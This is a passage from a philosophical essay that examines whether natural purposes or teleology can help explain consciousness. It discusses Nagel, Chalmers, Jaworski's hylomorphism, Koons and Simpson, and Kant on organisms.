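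Max's suggestion therefore weakens Carroll's case that consciousness must be physical, but it does not help Nagel. If physics alone determines how particles behave, it also determines which animals evolve, and consciousness becomes a side effect, which Nagel refuses to accept. He needs the bias to give mind a part in its own history, but that bias brings him into conflict with physics. Carroll quotes Nagel's August 2013 summary of the book in *The New York Times*, where he still maintained that biological evolution "must be more than just a physical process".

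Carroll also asks why the demand for explanation should stop at teleological laws. Nagel wants to know why the world is intelligible, so Carroll can ask him why the universe tends to produce minds. Nagel makes a similar complaint about theism, which he says leaves our understanding incomplete if we simply have to accept that there is a divine mind. He also concedes that all explanations end somewhere, so he would need to show that a law directed at mind is a better place to stop than the laws of physics. It is not clear that he has.

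### The comparison with Aristotle

Nagel presents natural teleology as a return to Aristotle, who also believed in ends without a designer. But the ends Aristotle described belong to individual living things. In his account, an acorn grows into an oak because it came from an oak, so the form that guides its growth already existed in the parent. Aristotle thought the kinds of living things had always existed, and he had no theory of how they first arose. Nagel's laws are supposed to explain how conscious creatures first arose, when there were no earlier ones for them to resemble.

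Aristotle's ends also do not compete with ordinary causes, so his account does not require physical processes to be indeterministic. Nagel's does, because his laws change the probabilities of physical events.

A review in Law & Liberty argues that purpose without intention makes sense in Aristotle's unchanging universe but not in an evolving one. A bacterium flourishes by doing what bacteria do, but if nature is also directed toward higher forms of life, it must also serve an end unrelated to its own good. The review compares this to buying a sweater online and finding a ten-dollar gift card in the parcel. The buyer would assume somebody had planned the extra gift, and the review argues that we should likewise suspect a designer if bacteria reliably lead to higher forms of life.

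Nagel can answer that the further end belongs to the laws and not to the bacterium. The bacterium need not have two functions, just as a falling stone does not have the function of obeying the law of gravity. The gift card suggests a plan because we know that shops make plans, but we do not know whether anything that makes plans lies behind the laws of nature. Nagel says he is "not confident" that teleology without intention makes sense, though he does not see why it would not.

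However, this answer makes his view less like Aristotle's. Aristotle's ends provide a standard for judging whether a particular bacterium or bat is in good or bad condition, but an end that belongs to the laws does not. If Nagel's laws had been a little weaker and no animals had evolved, no living thing would have been defective.

### Likelihood and coincidence

Yates thinks Nagel uses "intelligible" in two senses without distinguishing them. In one sense, a theory makes an outcome intelligible if it gives the outcome a probability above 0.5. In the other, it does so if the outcome is not a coincidence given the theory.

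A theory can show that an outcome is no coincidence without making it likely, or make it likely while leaving it a coincidence. Most heavy smokers do not die of lung cancer, but when one does, the smoking explains the death, and it is no coincidence that a smoker died that way. If the gardener had planted oaks all over the field, one would almost certainly have stood above the Roman coins, but it would still have been a coincidence that this one did.

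Yates argues that most ordinary events fail the requirement of likelihood if, as Nagel assumes, the laws of physics are not deterministic. A pleasant day, for example, may have been quite unlikely given the state of the atmosphere long before. If science could deal only with what was more likely than not, meteorology would not be a science unless there were also teleological laws for the weather.

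Nagel can reply that he demands more only where the outcome is remarkable, and that a particular day's weather isn't remarkable. Yates asks what makes consciousness remarkable, and suspects that the answer depends partly on our attitude toward it. If so, our attitude also affects whether consciousness needs a purpose to explain it. Nagel's best answer is probably that consciousness is systematic. A fine afternoon is a single event, whereas certain kinds of nervous system seem to go with experience wherever they occur. This difference is real, but it supports a demand for laws that link nervous systems to experiences, not yet for laws that make nervous systems likely.

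The requirement that consciousness not be a coincidence is more plausible, but the bias does not automatically meet it. Suppose one law raised the probability of complex brains to 0.6, and a separate law linked complex brains to experience. Conscious animals would then be likely, but it would still be a coincidence that the first law favoured the kind of brain that the second linked to experience, just as it was a coincidence that deep soil lay above the coins.

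To remove the coincidence, the law would have to favour brains *because* they are conscious. Such a law would answer the historical question of why a lifeless universe was likely to produce creatures that feel pain. But a law that favours bodies with experiences presupposes that some bodies have them. Nagel's panpsychism would have to explain why a burnt paw hurts, and he admits that this part of his theory has no content yet.

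## The objection that purposes are as objective as physical laws

Nagel thinks physics cannot explain why a burnt paw hurts, because physicists describe the world in terms that do not depend on any particular kind of experience. But biologists describe purposes in such terms too. The blog post *Thomas Nagel, Mind and Cosmos, An Unpublishable Review* (2013) objects that teleology "is not subjective either", so unless Nagel can explain how teleology would close the explanatory gap, his argument against materialism counts equally against his own proposal.

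The reviewer argues that anyone who rejects physical explanations of experience for Nagel's reason should also reject teleological ones, so the objection applies to other defenders of purpose too. He does not think Nagel has refuted materialism. The objection has four steps. A fact is "viewpoint-free" here if someone can fully understand it without sharing any particular kind of experience.

1. Only someone who can take up the right kind of viewpoint, at least roughly, can grasp what an experience is like.
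2. No body of viewpoint-free facts, however large, makes it intelligible that a creature has an experience of that kind.
3. Facts about purposes are viewpoint-free.
4. So facts about purposes do not make experience intelligible, either alone or together with the facts of physics.

The history of the bat example illustrates the problem. The zoologist Donald Griffin discovered echolocation in bats, and so learned what their shrieks are for. Nagel recalls in his 2024 preface to the bat essay that he had long conversations with Griffin in 1973–74, shortly before the essay appeared. He already knew what sonar was for when he asked what it is like for the bat, and knowing this did not answer his question.

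Step 2 is about why a creature has a certain experience, but it is easily misread as being about how to convey the experience to somebody else. Reviewing Nagel's book in *Mindfulness*, Scialabba (2016) summarises the philosopher Owen Flanagan's reply that scientists could know practically everything about a bat's experiences and lack only the ability to *have* them. The 2013 reviewer similarly says that imagining the bat's experience is irrelevant to explaining it. They are right that a theory of sonar need not give its readers a bat's experiences. But most people have burnt a finger, so they have the right viewpoint on that pain, and they still cannot see from the firing of C-fibres why a burn should hurt. Adding that C-fibres are for preventing injury does not help.

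Step 2 may still be too strong. In 1974 Nagel called it a mystery how the workings of a body could reveal the character of its experiences, but he did not claim that nobody would ever solve it. In the 2024 preface he complains that people misread him as placing consciousness beyond science. He thinks science has to expand to include what does not fit "the physical conception of objectivity". A more cautious version of step 2 would cover only the kinds of viewpoint-free facts we now understand. That version is enough for the objection, because the philosophers it targets appeal to kinds of purpose they believe we already understand.

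### Three meanings of "objective"

The objection is also easy to misstate, because "objective" has at least three meanings. Sometimes it means real, whatever anyone thinks, as when Scialabba attributes to Nagel the view that mind, value and truth have "real, objective, observer-independent existence". Pain is objective in this sense, since a man can have a toothache even if his dentist believes he is pretending. Nagel says that facts about experience are in one sense "perfectly objective", because one person can know what another's experience is like. The objection would fail if it relied on this meaning, since pains and purposes would both be objective.

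"Objective" can also mean free of bias. Tallis's review in The New Atlantis seems to conflate this meaning with Nagel's, since it describes objective science as an attempt to escape "the biases of subjectivity". But a bat's experience of sonar is not a bias. A nurse who sets aside her prejudices about which patients exaggerate will judge their pain more accurately, but the pain is still a feeling.

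In this objection, "objective" means independent of any particular point of view. Nagel describes physical facts as the kind that can be "observed and understood from many points of view", even by creatures with different senses. He treats objectivity as a matter of degree and compares it to a direction in which understanding can travel. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine even a bat's sonar.

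Purposes seem to be highly objective. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2003) discusses Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers also mentions a real counterpart, the Norwegian biologist Knut Nordby, who studied the physiology of colour vision although his eyes had no cones, the cells that make it possible. Nordby could not see red, but he could still understand what cones are for.

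On most philosophical accounts of purpose, an observer can identify the purposes of an animal's behavior and organs without knowing what it is like to be that animal. An observer can test whether a rat is seeking food by blocking a passage and seeing whether the rat goes round. To find out what the rat's heart was selected for, a biologist needs to know which of its ancestors left offspring and why.

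Defenders of natural purpose often try to show that purposes are real and not merely projected by observers. Even if they succeed, they will have shown only that purposes are objective in the same sense as pain. If purposes did depend on the observer, that would not help them either, because whether a burnt paw hurts does not depend on how a biologist describes it.

### Structure, dynamics and purpose

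Chalmers makes a related argument without mentioning viewpoints. He argues that physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics, and that anything one can deduce from such a description is also about structure and dynamics. But truths about consciousness are not of this kind, so one cannot deduce them from physics.

"Structure" includes the arrangement of particles and fields in space and time, and properties such as mass and charge, which physicists define by their mathematical form and their effects on other things. "Dynamics" is how all this changes over time. A physicist with unlimited powers of reasoning might deduce chemistry from physics, and biology from chemistry, but would arrive only at more complicated structures and patterns of behaviour. Chalmers does not think a better physics would help. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures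 and laws but did not explain subjective experience.

Whether purposes are an exception depends on the definition of structure. Stoljar examines three definitions in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* and contends that the argument fails on all of them.

- **Relations.** If structural truths are truths about relations, one can deduce other kinds of truth from them. For example, the distances between points determine the shape of the region they make up, and a shape is not a relation.
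- **Properties that depend on relations.** The philosopher Derk Pereboom includes properties that a thing has only because of how its parts are related, as may be true of a brain's shape. Stoljar replies that nobody has shown that the feeling of touching velvet is not a property of this sort.
- **Vocabulary.** In a 2010 book, Chalmers counts a truth as structural if one can state it using only terms for space, time and laws of nature, along with mathematics and logic. The word "charge", for example, gives way to a description of the role that charge plays in the laws.

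Stoljar objects to the last definition because Chalmers elsewhere explains spatial words as referring to whatever normally causes our experiences of space. A truth about space would then imply that there are such experiences, so some structural truths would imply truths about consciousness after all. In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Roelofs replies that a small change to the relevant premise avoids this result, and that there are independent reasons for the change.

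The argument about viewpoints avoids most of this dispute because it does not need a definition of structure. Nagel also has an answer to the point about spatial words. If a Martian without eyes could understand lightning, it could perhaps also understand space without sharing our experience of it.

Chalmers's 2010 definition can still be used to classify purposes. Hawthorne and Nolan's law, on which a rock always takes the path that approaches the centre of the Earth fastest, is stated only in terms of distance, time and law. It is therefore structural, even though it includes an end. A law that made complex bodies more probable would also be structural. The 2013 reviewer doubts that evolution has any such tendency, citing some male anglerfish, which attach themselves to a female and become something like a simple parasite. But Kroll takes being directed at an end as basic, and "directed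 at" is not on Chalmers's list of permitted terms. If Kroll is right, some truths about purpose cannot be stated in the language of structure and dynamics.

The objectivity of purposes is not yet a reason to think that they explain experience. Chalmers considers whether an intermediate notion, such as representation, might connect brain functions with consciousness. He replies that if the notion can be analysed in terms of functions, it does not explain consciousness, and if it can't, the functions do not explain the notion. Suppose the notion is purpose. If purpose is only the ability to correct for disturbances, as in a thermostat, then physics explains purpose, but purpose does not explain pain. If purpose is basic, physics does not explain it. Its defenders never claimed otherwise, but they still have to show how purpose leads to pain.

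In a footnote, Chalmers mentions a kind of theory that he finds hard to classify. It would explain consciousness by principles that physics cannot explain and that are stated without mentioning consciousness. By his definitions it is neither reductive nor nonreductive, though he generally groups it with the nonreductive theories. An example would be a theory that explained pain by basic purposes and described those purposes without mentioning experience. Chalmers leaves room for such a theory but gives no reason to expect one to succeed.

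Basic purposes would have been more useful to the vitalists, who believed that life involves something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. According to Chalmers, they wanted to explain growth, reproduction, adaptation and so on, which they thought no physical mechanism could produce. C. D. Broad, a British philosopher who held this view in 1925, thought that being alive simply means behaving in certain ways, and he treated consciousness as a different matter. A basic purpose that guided each embryo toward its adult form would have explained what puzzled the vitalists about embryos, but it would not have shown whether an embryo feels anything.

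### A creature with purposes but no experience

Someone who believes in basic purposes can say that Chalmers's zombies, which are physically identical to us but feel nothing, are easy to conceive only because a physical description leaves purposes out. We can test this by adding purposes to the description and checking whether zombies are still easy to conceive.

Imagine a creature that is physically just like a dog and also has purposes of its own. It pulls its paw out of a fire in order to protect the paw, and this tendency does not reduce to the workings of its nerves and muscles. It can be in good or bad condition by the standard of its kind, so a burnt paw is a defect. In case purposes depend on evolutionary history, suppose also that natural selection favoured its ancestors' nerves because they prevented injury. But it has no experiences, so the burn does not hurt.

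This description does not seem to contain a contradiction. Nagel argued similarly in 1974 that experience cannot be analysed in terms of functional or intentional states, because one could attribute such states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. There are probably also real, though much simpler, cases of purpose without experience. For example, a human embryo in its second week has no nerve cells, but on most philosophical accounts of purpose it is already developing toward birth.

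Nagel added that such robots might not exist, since anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. But he thought we could not discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. Similarly, anything with a dog's purposes may have to feel pain, and the example does not need to rule this out. It seems that someone who fully understood the creature's purposes would still not see that the burn must hurt, as they would if purposes made pain intelligible.

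Perhaps we can conceive of the creature only because we do not understand purpose well enough. Stoljar defends a similar reply to the zombie argument. He thinks that physics may one day describe properties quite unlike those it describes now, and that zombies seem possible because we are ignorant of these properties. The same could be true of purposes. But then pain is explained by something we have yet to learn about purposes, and our current theories of goals, functions and powers do not indicate what it might be.

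A more serious difficulty is whether the creature can have *all* our purposes. People take aspirin to stop a headache and go to concerts to hear music. A creature that feels nothing can have the goal of protecting its paw, but not of easing its own pain, since it has none. The example therefore supports step 3 for purposes that we can describe without mentioning experience, such as avoiding injury or finding food, but it does not settle whether the step is true of other purposes.

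### Leaving experience to the constituents of matter

A defender of Nagel could accept the whole argument. Thomas suggests that Nagel introduced teleological laws because he doubted that panpsychism could explain how conscious creatures arose. If so, the two parts of his theory explain different things. The mental or protomental nature of matter explains why a burnt paw hurts, and the teleological laws explain why the universe was likely to produce animals with paws. Nagel can then agree that purposes do not explain why the burn hurts.

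Mental constituents have a better chance than purposes of escaping the objection. Step 2 concerns only viewpoint-free facts, and if particles have experiences, facts about what those experiences are like are not viewpoint-free. The 2013 reviewer therefore goes too far in claiming that if Nagel is right about the gap, no theory can close it, whether dualist, emergentist or teleological. Chalmers allows a similar exception to his own argument. He takes seriously the idea that physics describes what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and that their unknown inner nature helps to account for consciousness.

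However, Nagel claims only that the constituents of matter are protomental, so they need not have experiences. If someone could fully understand protomental properties without taking up a particular viewpoint, step 2 would apply to them too. If not, step 2 may not apply, but the properties are then at least as hard to understand as the experiences they are supposed to explain. Nagel calls them "completely indescribable" in a passage that Thomas quotes, and Thomas notes that Nagel is also troubled by how they could have a location in space.

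Another problem with the reply is that it leaves matter's mental aspect, rather than purpose, to explain subjective experience. Suppose matter has the nature Nagel describes, but there are no teleological laws and the first brains formed by luck. If his account of matter explains pain at all, it explains the pain of animals with those brains equally well. Now suppose there are teleological laws but matter has no mental aspect. Brains would have been likely to appear, but we would know no more than before about why anything hurts. Purposes may still help to explain why there are conscious animals, but this is less than many people hoped for when they proposed to bring purpose back.

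It is also doubtful that Nagel can keep the two parts separate. As Thomas explains, Nagel thinks that a theory of why certain creatures are conscious must be connected to a theory of how they arose. Otherwise it would be a coincidence that the laws favoured conscious bodies, so the laws must favour those bodies because they are conscious. But nobody could fully understand such a law without knowing what consciousness is, so facts about its end may not be viewpoint-free.

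In the 2024 preface, Nagel says he still sees promise in his older idea that the mental and the physical have a common basis, and he does not mention teleological laws. He may still accept them, since his subject there is the mind–body problem and not the history of life, but the preface suggests that he looks elsewhere for an answer to the constitutive question.

Philosophers who want purpose itself to help explain experience have to reject one of the premises. Some, who follow Aristotle in treating a living thing's form as basic, deny step 2 because they think the gap appears only when we describe the body without its form. Others deny step 3 because they think every living thing has a point of view, since things can go well or badly for it. One could also deny step 3 only for purposes such as easing a headache, which nobody could fully understand without knowing what a headache feels like.

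## The reply that form removes the problem of consciousness

William Jaworski (2020) argues in *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness* that Chalmers's hard problem arises only if hylomorphism is false. Hylomorphism is the view that a living thing is matter organised by a form, and that the form is a basic principle of explanation. Jaworski thinks the gap between body and experience appears only when a description of the body leaves something out. If he is right, a description that includes the form leaves nothing about experience unexplained. He would therefore reject the claim that viewpoint-free facts can never make an experience intelligible.

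Jaworski compares people who believe in the hard problem to an obstinate vitalist who hears a full account of how an organism feeds, grows and reproduces, and complains that it leaves out "vital spirit". Chalmers had already answered this comparison. He said that vitalists posited vital spirit to explain life, but nobody posits consciousness to explain something else, because it is one of the facts that need explaining. Jaworski agrees that people have experiences. But he thinks the idea that a complete account of an animal's activities could leave them out comes from a theory, just as vital spirit did.

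### Form as something an organism does

Jaworski usually writes "structure" instead of "form". In his example, a man called Godehard is inside a leakproof bag when several tons of force crush it. The bag still contains the same materials, but nothing in it can think or feel any more, so the difference seems to lie in how the materials were organised. However, Jaworski does not identify form with any particular arrangement of parts, because Socrates remains Socrates when he moves his limbs or his organs shift a little.

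Jaworski uses Aristotle's chemistry to show what form does. Aristotle thought the human body contains earth, which naturally moves down, and fire, which naturally moves up. If nothing prevented it, the two would separate, and Socrates would end up as a heap of earth on the ground. His form keeps the earth and fire together in the right proportions. Jaworski thinks the same account works for whatever materials physicists discover.

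Form cannot be one more ingredient, because something would then have to unite it with the other ingredients, and something else would have to unite that with the rest. If the form could unite them without help, we might as well say that Socrates does it. Jaworski concludes that Socrates's form is an activity, in which he holds together and regulates the materials of his body for as long as he lives. When he jumps, his materials explain why he comes down again, and this activity explains why his body stays together.

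An organism's other activities follow the same pattern. Someone who throws a baseball coordinates what her nerves, her muscles and the ball do. On Jaworski's view, this coordination is a power of the whole person that none of her parts has. Physicists leave it out because they study materials that could be organised in many ways. Even a perfect account of her nerves and muscles would therefore not fully describe the throw.

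### Seeing a tomato

Jaworski thinks perceiving is also a coordinated activity. A complete account of Socrates seeing a ripe tomato has three parts.

1. **The powers of the perceiver and the object.** Socrates has the power to see the tomato, and the tomato has the power to be seen by him. They exercise these powers together, as water and salt do when the salt dissolves.
2. **The subsystems.** Socrates's eyes, nerves and muscles have powers of their own, and so do the parts of the tomato.
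3. **The coordination.** This unites everything the subsystems do into a single event, Socrates's seeing the tomato.

The coordination takes time. From any one spot, a tomato does not look the same shade of red all over. A skilled painter who adds some grey, and some white near the top, gets closer to how it looks than a child who paints it a single red. Socrates discovers its uniform colour by moving around it, because he has a practical understanding of how its appearance changes as he moves. Jaworski takes this account of perception from the psychologist James Gibson and the philosopher Alva Noë, among others.

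He holds that the three parts cover every aspect of the perception, including what it is like. Seeing the tomato *is* the coordinated activity, so nothing has to add the experience afterwards. The details are for scientists to discover.

This explains rather well how a tomato can look red all over even though no single view shows its whole surface. But the explanation refers to how the tomato looks from each position. If the description includes these appearances, it already includes experience. If it includes only movements, signals and reflected light, we can still ask why the tomato looks like anything to Socrates.

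### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson used Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room, to argue against physicalism. Mary already knows every physical fact about colour vision, but when she sees something red for the first time, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that she learns a fact that is not physical.

Many physicalists reply that Mary learns no new fact. According to the "ability hypothesis" of David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, she gains only the ability to imagine, remember and recognise colours. Jaworski doesn't need this reply, because he denies that all facts are physical. On his account, Mary knew what the subsystems do but not how a perceiver coordinates them. She learns new facts about this coordination when she sees a colour herself.

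One might object that Mary could also have read a book about the coordination. Jaworski accepts this, but says that she would not fully understand the book. Describing mauve as a bit like magenta with more grey and blue helps only someone who has seen those colours. A description can therefore be complete even if some readers cannot use it to imagine the experience. He adds that a complete description of throwing a baseball will not enable a reader to throw one.

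Jaworski is right that an explanation need not convey the experience, but the baseball example seems to support the physicalists. Someone who practises until she can throw well gains a skill, but she need not discover any fact that the description left out. If seeing red is like throwing, Mary gains an ability, as Lewis and Nemirow say.

Suppose instead that Mary does learn a fact, and that nobody could fully understand it without having seen colours. Then some facts about the coordination are not viewpoint-free. Jaworski could use them to explain experience without contradicting the claim that viewpoint-free facts cannot explain it. But they would be facts about what seeing red is like, which is what he set out to explain.

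### The charge of begging the question

The most common objection to Jaworski is that someone could accept everything he says about coordination and still ask why it comes with experience. He replies that the objector may be thinking only of the subsystems, which are all a physicalist would describe, or may be imagining how little Mary would get from the description and blaming the description for it. Jaworski argues that an objector who has all three parts in mind and still thinks experience is missing is assuming that hylomorphism is false, which is what the objection was supposed to show.

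Jaworski also compares experience with water. People first identified water as the clear liquid that quenches thirst, and later found out that it is H₂O. Similarly, we may first identify seeing red by what it is like, and later discover that it is a certain coordinated activity. But chemists can explain what water does from the behaviour of its molecules, as with heat in Levine's example, whereas nobody has explained from a perceiver's coordination why red looks the way it does.

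Critics can bring the same charge of begging the question against Jaworski. He assumes that his three-part description covers everything about perception, including what it is like, which is what the objector doubts. Closer to Truth's *Jaworski's Hylomorphism* similarly objects that taking structure as basic "almost embeds the desired conclusion in the definitional premise".

Jaworski can answer that he was trying only to show that anyone who believes in the hard problem must reject hylomorphism, not to prove that hylomorphism is true. But whether they must reject it depends on what "hylomorphism" includes. Someone might agree that form is basic and that it makes Socrates a single living thing, yet doubt that his experiences are nothing more than coordinated activities. Jaworski counts both claims as part of hylomorphism, so this person rejects it in his sense, but only because of the second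 claim. His conclusion then amounts to little more than the claim that people who think experience is more than coordinated activity disagree with those who don't.

A reader of Jaworski's blog post *Hylomorphism and Mind-Body Problems* asked how structure provides for consciousness. Jaworski replied that this kind of question "cannot legitimately arise" within his theory, because explanation stops at structure. On his view, we can ask how certain materials came to be part of Socrates, and the answer may be that he ate them. We can also ask how Socrates' nervous system and surroundings came to be coordinated on a particular occasion. But we cannot ask how the coordination turns many events into a single act of seeing, because that is simply what it does.

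This may be a good answer to a question about unity, but the reader asked about consciousness. Digestion also coordinates the work of many organs, and most of the time it doesn't feel like anything. So coordination alone is not enough for experience, and one can ask what else is needed without denying that form is basic. Closer to Truth makes the related point that Jaworski does not distinguish between kinds of structure. He could leave scientists to find out which kinds of coordination are conscious. But if they only drew up a list, it would record what needs explaining without explaining it, which is the fault Nagel found in lists of brain states and experiences.

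Hylomorphists have worked mostly on unity. In *Hylemorphism as a Generalised Research Programme*, a symposium held in July 2026, Oderberg and Tahko describe the recent revival as chiefly a theory of substance, or of what makes something a single thing of a certain kind. The symposium proposes extending hylomorphism beyond that subject.

### Powers and zombies

Jaworski admits that at least one argument against him, the zombie argument, does not seem to beg the question. He believes that any exact physical duplicate of Socrates would have the same form. If form accounts for experience, a duplicate that feels nothing is impossible, so he has to explain what is wrong with the argument that it is possible.

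He uses the theory of powers to reject the step from what we can clearly conceive to what is possible. If properties are powers, what a property does is part of what it is, and two powers are the same only if they would have the same effects in all the same circumstances. On this theory, electrons that keep their charge but attract one another are impossible, even though we can imagine them, because a property that made them attract one another would not be the same charge. We find out what is possible by discovering which powers exist, which usually takes experiments. If the powers of human matter produce experience when the matter has a human form, they do so in every possible case.

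Chalmers calls necessities of this kind "strong necessities" and gives six reasons for rejecting them. Most of these depend on his view that whatever we can coherently conceive corresponds to some possible world. He thinks even the thought that water might not have been H₂O corresponds to one, where some other clear, drinkable liquid fills the rivers. Jaworski denies that every conception must correspond to a possible world. He also argues that his necessities follow from a general theory of properties, so they are neither inexplicable nor introduced to save materialism.

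He gives several examples of how conceptions can go wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen long believed that Thanksgiving was on the last Thursday of November, and that this was the fourth Thursday. He didn't notice that these could be different days until November 2000, which had five Thursdays. Another philosopher, Eric Marcus, points out that imagining a happy family without imagining their toes is not the same as imagining a happy family without toes. Likewise, someone who imagines a person's body and behaviour without imagining the person's experiences has not yet imagined a zombie.

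These examples are less useful to Jaworski than they appear. Chalmers's argument is about what we could still conceive after ideal reflection, and checking a calendar would quickly correct Sorensen's mistake. If Marcus is right, people who think they have conceived of a zombie have not done so. Both examples therefore cast doubt on whether zombies are conceivable. Jaworski's reason for thinking that zombies could be conceivable but impossible comes instead from the theory of powers.

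Seager (2016), reviewing Jaworski's *Structure and the Metaphysics of Mind*, asks why there could not be a different set of powers that matched ours in every respect physicists describe but failed to produce consciousness in a human body. For example, a property called "charge-2" might attract and repel exactly as charge does, but brains made with it would feel nothing. By Jaworski's standard, charge-2 is not charge, so a creature made with it would not be an exact duplicate of anyone. But it would complain of toothache just as we do, and no physicist could detect the difference. Jaworski could answer that only the powers of the actual world determine what is possible, but he would then have to explain why charge exists and charge-2 does not. Without such an explanation, Seager suspects that Jaworski has solved the problem only by "conceptual fiat".

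Even if zombies are impossible, we may not understand why. Nagel also thinks that experience and nerve activity are necessarily connected, but he says that nobody yet has the concepts to see what connects them. If all powers have their effects necessarily, the connection between C-fibres and pain could not have been otherwise, but knowing this does not make the connection any clearer.

Physicalists can use the same argument. Seager finds nothing particularly hylomorphic about it, and Allen (2022) argues in *Powers and the hard problem of consciousness* that most physicalists who take properties to be powers need not worry about conceivability arguments. Jaworski concedes that physicalists could copy his reply to Chalmers, and could also say that Mary lacks the background to understand a complete physical description. He does not think this matters, since he set out to show only that hylomorphists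 have no hard problem. He also recommends hylomorphism as a fallback for physicalists who give up their view on other grounds. But if physicalists can give the same replies without believing in forms, the replies do not show that form is what closes the gap.

### What purpose adds to organisation

Purpose plays a very small part in Jaworski's argument. He says that powers are directed at their effects, but in that sense even an electron's charge has an end. In his three-part description of seeing a tomato, he does not mention what seeing is for. His argument rests entirely on organisation, which one can accept without believing in natural ends.

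One can also believe that organisation is real without being a hylomorphist. *Hylomorphism and the new mechanist philosophy in biology, neuroscience, and psychology* (2017) points out that the "new mechanists", who explain living things by how their parts and activities are organised, believe this too. Seager gives the example of three steel rods held in a triangle by tight springs. The triangle has a structure and resists outside forces, but hardly anyone would say it has a form in Aristotle's sense.

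To exclude such cases, Jaworski requires that a genuine form give the whole thing powers that physics cannot explain. He accepts that hylomorphism will prove false if physicists ever describe these structures completely. He also holds that the physical state of the world necessitates everything else, and that no physical law is broken. Seager finds it hard to see what the new powers could then do.

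Simpson (2023), in *Hylomorphism*, takes this criticism further. On Jaworski's theory, the particles in a thrower's arm have the same powers as they would have anywhere else, and those powers seem to determine where the arm goes. If they do, the thrower's own power to throw makes no difference. Simpson prefers Robert Koons's version of hylomorphism, in which form transforms the parts rather than merely arranging them. While a particle belongs to an animal, its powers derive from the animal's, so they cannot independently determine where the arm goes. Simpson thinks that physics allows this. On Barbara Drossel and George Ellis's recent interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, large objects at ordinary temperatures affect what the particles around them do.

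Purpose has a real job in this theory. Simpson adapts Koons's definition of an "instrument", on which something is an instrument of an organism if it meets two conditions:

- each of its significant powers derives from a power of the organism;
- exercising that power would contribute to one of the organism's natural ends.

Simpson compares billiard balls with the building of a house. We can explain the balls' movements one collision at a time, but we cannot explain why builders do things in a certain order without mentioning the house. He thinks staying alive is more like building, except that the goal comes from the animal's own form.

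The form also sets a standard. If an orca tears off part of a seal's flipper, the seal still has a flipper, and the flipper is still for swimming. Simpson's explanation is that a power can belong to a creature's nature even when an individual lacks it. For example, human nature includes a capacity to laugh at what is funny, but someone who never laughs is still human. Such a standard is harder to find in Jaworski's theory, because his forms are what individual organisms are actually doing.

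However, this standard concerns how organs and organisms ought to work. Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, lists three problems for materialists: where to place the qualities we experience, how thoughts can be about things, and how organs can have functions. He sets the first aside and uses natural ends to address the other two.

We can apply Koons's theory to the first problem. If a dog burns its paw and feels nothing, something is wrong with the dog, because feeling pain belongs to its nature and helps it avoid injury. This seems true, and a description of particles would not tell us as much. But the theory implies it only because it already counts feeling pain among the things dogs do by nature. Koons lists sensation among the powers that are probably basic to living things. In another manuscript, he complains that dualists and idealists have to accept a gap between natural phenomena and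 sensations. He may avoid this gap by making sensation a basic power of animals, but he does not explain sensation.

### Forms and entangled particles

David Charles, who reads Aristotle as treating anger and hot blood as a single thing, also rejects Jaworski's account of form. For Charles, form is what explains an animal's structure, not the structure itself. Simpson and Koons (2025), in *The Entanglement Problem for Psychological Hylomorphism*, are sympathetic to his view. They write that the hard problem "loses its sting" if experiences are not purely mental and an animal's body is not purely physical. They add that this requires rejecting Galileo's claim that bodies lack the colours and other qualities we perceive.

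Their objection comes from quantum physics. Physicists can prepare two particles so that if one turns out to be "spin up" along a certain direction, the other will be "spin down" along the same direction, however far apart they are. When physicists measure the particles along different directions, the correlation between the results depends on the angle between those directions. The physicist John Bell showed that spins fixed in each particle beforehand could not produce these correlations.

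A particle's behavior can therefore depend on a larger system to which it belongs. Particles become "entangled" in this way by interacting, and they have been interacting since the Big Bang, so the larger system may be the whole universe. This is a problem for Charles, who thinks the physical properties of a dog's particles derive from the dog. If the dog's form determines only its mental powers, his view becomes a kind of dualism. If the dog is merely part of a larger physical whole, his view becomes a kind of physicalism. In both cases, the separation between mind and body that he hoped to avoid comes back.

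Simpson and Koons suggest six repairs. Koons proposes a "group form", which many substances share, much as citizens share in the life of a city, while Simpson proposes a form for the cosmos as a whole. Two of the six repairs allow that the cosmos may have mental properties. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) had already described a cosmos that develops toward ends it intends, and had argued against Sean Carroll that this need not change any known law of physics. But if a cosmic mind intends the ends of nature, the theory explains purpose by mind and needs some other explanation of mind.

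Hanna (2024), in *Consciousness Is a Form of Life*, makes nature purposive without starting from a mind. He describes a continuity from the Big Bang, through one-way flows of energy, to organisms and then to conscious minds, a view he defended again in January 2026. If he is right, the appearance of conscious animals is less surprising, which bears on the historical question. On the constitutive question, he and Michelle Maiese hold that the mental and the physical necessarily go together in living creatures like us, and that this necessity does not follow from the meanings of the words alone. That would rule out zombies, but like Jaworski's theory of powers, it does not explain why a burnt paw has to hurt.

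## The reply that living things have a point of view

Events can be bad for a living thing, as a drought is for a tree, but not for a stone. Some philosophers conclude that every living thing has a point of view from which events can be good or bad. If an organism's purposes belong to that point of view, nobody could fully understand them from outside in the way a physicist can understand lightning. Purposes would then not be viewpoint-free, so they might help to explain experience.

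### Kant on organisms

This idea developed from the work of Immanuel Kant, although he did not draw that conclusion. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant called an organism a "natural purpose", which he defined as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself" (quoted in Weber and Varela, *Life after Kant*, 2002). A tree, for example, grows leaves from materials it takes in, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The parts of a watch also work together, but no wheel makes or repairs another. A watch serves a purpose outside itself, telling people the time, whereas an organism's purpose is to keep itself going.

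Kant thought human beings have to judge organisms in this way because of how human reason works. We cannot understand how mechanical laws alone would produce even a blade of grass, so we think of the grass as if it existed for an end. This does not tell us whether it really does. In *Teleology Rises from the Grave*, Asma describes a tradition of biologists and philosophers who followed Kant in using purposes as a helpful method without believing in them. Weber and Varela think many of these followers misread Kant as claiming that organisms are really just mechanisms, when he thought we cannot know whether they are.

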